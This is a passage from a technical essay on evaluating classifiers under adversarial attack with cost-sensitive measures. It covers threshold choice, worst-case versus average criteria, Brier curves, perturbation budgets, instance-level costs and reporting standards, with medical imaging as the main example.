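An intermediate threshold works best because each cost curve is flat at its lowest point. Lowering the threshold slightly from −1.15 adds almost nothing to the cost on unaltered inputs but noticeably reduces the cost on attacked ones. Similarly, raising it slightly from −2.30 adds almost nothing to the cost on attacked inputs but noticeably reduces the cost on unaltered ones.

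The break-even point also depends on which inputs attackers alter. If they alter only sensitive inputs, the threshold of −2.30 is the better of the two only when they alter more than about 60% of those inputs.

The mix of clean and attacked images in a test can fix π without anyone choosing it. *Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system, classification or detection?* (2020) proposes a risk measure for a system that can also reject suspicious images. The measure multiplies the number of each kind of error by a penalty and adds the totals for clean and attacked images. The number of images of each type therefore acts as a weight, and using equal numbers amounts to assuming that half of all images are attacked.

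### Average or worst case?

A purely worst-case criterion sets π to 1, so it excludes performance on unaltered inputs. The pay-off matrix of Hartnett and colleagues does the same, because all its columns are attacks.

The case for an average is that defenders usually know something about their attackers, even if they can't predict each move. In *Adversarial classification* (2018), the defender assigns a probability to each alteration the attacker could make. Suppose half of all mail is spam, and a certain text makes up 1% of legitimate mail and 0.2% of spam. Without an attacker, a message with this text has a 17% probability of being spam. Now suppose another text makes up 5% of spam, and the defender thinks there is a 20% chance that a spammer will rewrite it as the first text. That raises the first text's share of spam from 0.2% to 1.2%, and the probability that a message with this text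 is spam rises to 55%. A defender who assumed that spammers always rewrite it would put the probability at 84% and block more legitimate mail.

A useless classifier can also score best on a worst-case criterion. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) gives an example in which half the inputs belong to one class and lie at 0, while the rest belong to a second class and lie at −1 or 1 equally often. An attacker can move any input by up to 1. Each of two simple classifiers gets a quarter of the inputs wrong without an attack and all of them wrong under attack. Choosing between the two at random lowers the error under attack to three quarters. A classifier that always predicts the same class lowers it further, to one half, but makes twice as many errors as the others when there is no attack.

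The argument for measuring the worst case is that attackers respond to the defence. Suppose a defender expects attacks on 10% of inputs and picks the threshold of −1.24 from the table. If attackers discover that this classifier is easy to fool and start altering 70% of inputs, the average cost rises to 0.52, above the 0.50 of a program that always raises the alarm. Unlike a worst-case figure, an average also requires an estimate of π, which may not be available for a new system.

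A defender who can't estimate π, the share of attacked inputs, can look for a threshold whose cost stays close to the minimum whatever π is. In the two-normal model, the cost at a threshold of −1.6 is never more than 0.03 above the minimum. The largest gap is 0.12 at a threshold of −1.15 and 0.10 at −2.30.

### Plotting cost against the cost ratio

Hartnett and colleagues used one cost matrix and warned that their conclusions might change with another. With two classes, a plot can show the result for every cost ratio at once. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, describe a version called the Brier curve. The horizontal axis is $c = c_f/(c_f+c_m)$, which is also the threshold of the minimum-cost rule. The vertical axis is

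$$\text{loss}(c) = 2\big[(1-c)\,m(c) + c\,f(c)\big]$$

where $m(c)$ and $f(c)$ are the misses and false alarms at that threshold, as shares of all inputs. At $c = 1/2$ the loss equals the ordinary error rate.

The plot should include two straight lines, one for always answering "malignant" and one for always answering "benign". They cross where $c$ equals the share of malignant images. A model is useful only where its curve lies below both lines.

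These lines can change a conclusion. If the decisions of models A and B stay fixed, B has a lower cost than A under attack when a miss costs more than 20 times as much as a false alarm. But at any ratio above 16, always answering "malignant" has a lower cost than either model. In practice, a developer would lower the threshold as the ratio rises, so the decisions are recalculated at each point on the curve.

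Millard and colleagues also draw a second curve that uses the best threshold for each ratio, found on the test data. The gap between the curves is the loss from poor calibration. On attacked inputs, the gap also includes the loss from using a threshold chosen for unaltered inputs. In the two-normal model under full attack, the gap is 0.618 − 0.495, or about 0.12, before rescaling.

With only two classes, a tester can plot the attacked curve without running a new attack for every cost ratio, because the attacker's best move doesn't depend on the costs. The tester can record the most extreme probability of malignancy reached for each image and apply every threshold to it. With more classes, the best attack changes with the costs, so the tester has to vary one cost at a time, such as the cost of a miss, and repeat the attack at each value.

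The measure only needs to cover plausible cost ratios. Flores and colleagues average the cost over a plausible interval and show that this can reverse the ranking of models obtained by averaging over all ratios. In their example, doctors disagree about whether the risk threshold for offering the drug tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer should be 1.66%, 2% or 3%, which corresponds to cost ratios between about 59 and 32. Flores and colleagues adapted one model to the 2% threshold. Averaged over all ratios, it scored much worse than three other models (0.0415 compared with 0.0263, where lower is better). Averaged between 1.66% and 3%, it scored about 18% better than they did. The ranking within the interval held when the ends of the interval were moved moderately.

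An average over cost ratios depends on how the costs are scaled. The Brier curve keeps the sum of the two costs at 2, so raising the ratio from 1 to 10 raises the cost of a miss from 1 to 1.82. Decision curves, the usual tool in medicine, keep the cost of a miss at 1 and lower the cost of a false alarm to 0.1. Millard and colleagues prove that the same model is best under both methods at any single ratio, but the model with the best average can differ. The scale should therefore come from the application. For example, a missed prostate cancer may take more years of life from a younger patient than from an older one.

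### Plotting cost against the budget

A single perturbation budget is as arbitrary as a single cost ratio. In the two-normal model under full attack, the threshold of −1.15 has a lower cost than −2.30 up to a budget of about 0.26 and a higher cost beyond it. Someone comparing the two at a budget of 0.1 would therefore choose −1.15, while someone comparing them at 0.5 would choose −2.30.

Zhang and Evans varied the perturbation budget for two tasks, protecting the digit 9 and the dog class. Their cost-sensitive networks beat the uniform ones at every budget tested, and the advantage grew with the budget. Xin and colleagues found the largest gains at ℓ2 budgets up to 1 and no gains much beyond 1.5, where no method could certify much robustness.

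Such a plot also helps check the attack. A larger budget allows every change a smaller one does, so the worst-case cost cannot fall as the budget grows. If the measured cost falls by more than chance would explain, the attack has missed errors it could have caused.

### Costs that differ from case to case

A cost matrix gives every missed tumour the same cost, but errors of the same kind can differ in importance. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* assigns a cost $w_i$ to each input and measures

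$$\text{normalised excess cost} = \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The denominator is the cost of getting every input wrong. If all costs are equal, the measure is the ordinary error rate.

The cost of each error can be calculated from votes on the correct label. If ten people vote on whether a comment is toxic, the cost of misclassifying it is the absolute value of $\ln\frac{\text{yes}+1}{\text{no}+1}$, where "yes" and "no" are the numbers of votes. A unanimous vote gives 2.40 and a vote of six to four gives 0.34, so an error on the unanimous comment counts about seven times as much. If the label depends on whether a measurement exceeds a limit, such as blood pressure above 130, the cost is the distance between the measurement and the limit.

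| Task | Error rate | Normalised excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| Injured turkeys | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| High blood pressure | 21.7% | 14.8% |
| Wild or cultivated plants | 11.7% | 10.4% |

Most errors on the comments were therefore on borderline cases. The new measure ranked models in almost the same order as the error rate did, with a rank correlation of about 0.95 to 0.98, so it seldom changed which model looked best. Its value also depends on the formula used to turn votes into costs, and a different formula halved the figure for toxic comments to 0.86%.

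Disagreement measures how ambiguous a case is, which may have little to do with harm. If doctors split six to four over a faint malignant tumour, missing it can be as deadly as missing an obvious one, but this formula would give it a seventh of the cost. The method suits cases where the label is a matter of judgement. For card fraud, the payment amount is a better basis for the cost.

The paper did not test attacked inputs. Borderline inputs usually need the smallest change to be misclassified, so an ordinary attack would probably cause many low-cost errors. The measure would then make the classifier look safer than its robust accuracy suggests. A fair test would target high-cost inputs, especially if the attacker can choose which inputs to alter.

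### What a trustworthy evaluation states

Readers need the cost matrix and its source. Costs may come from a patient survey, a bank's accounts or a researcher's guess, and these sources deserve different amounts of trust. If the costs are guessed, the plot should cover a wider range of cost ratios. A table of errors by true and predicted class, with and without an attack, is just as useful because it lets readers apply their own costs to the same decisions.

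The evaluation should also state the decision rule, including any calibration and the data used to choose it. The attack has to target that rule, and its description should include the norm, the budget, the number of steps and what the attacker knows about the costs. If attacks are rare, the description should also include their assumed share π.

Average costs need confidence intervals more than accuracy does, because a few misses can make up most of the total cost. In the constructed example without an attack, the accuracies of 95.0% ± 1.4 for A and 87.0% ± 2.1 for B clearly differ. The average costs are 0.32 ± 0.11 for A and 0.22 ± 0.06 for B, so 1,000 images are too few to be sure that B has the lower average cost. Comparing the models image by image can help. If A also misses every tumour that B misses, and B also flags every benign image that A flags, the difference is 0.10 ± 0.09, which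 narrowly excludes zero and favours B.

Finally, every table of costs should include the lowest-cost classifier that ignores the input. In the example, that classifier always answers "malignant" and has a cost of 0.90, with or without an attack. Model B's cost under attack is 0.75, only 17% lower, and a reader could not tell this from its robust accuracy of 56.5%.
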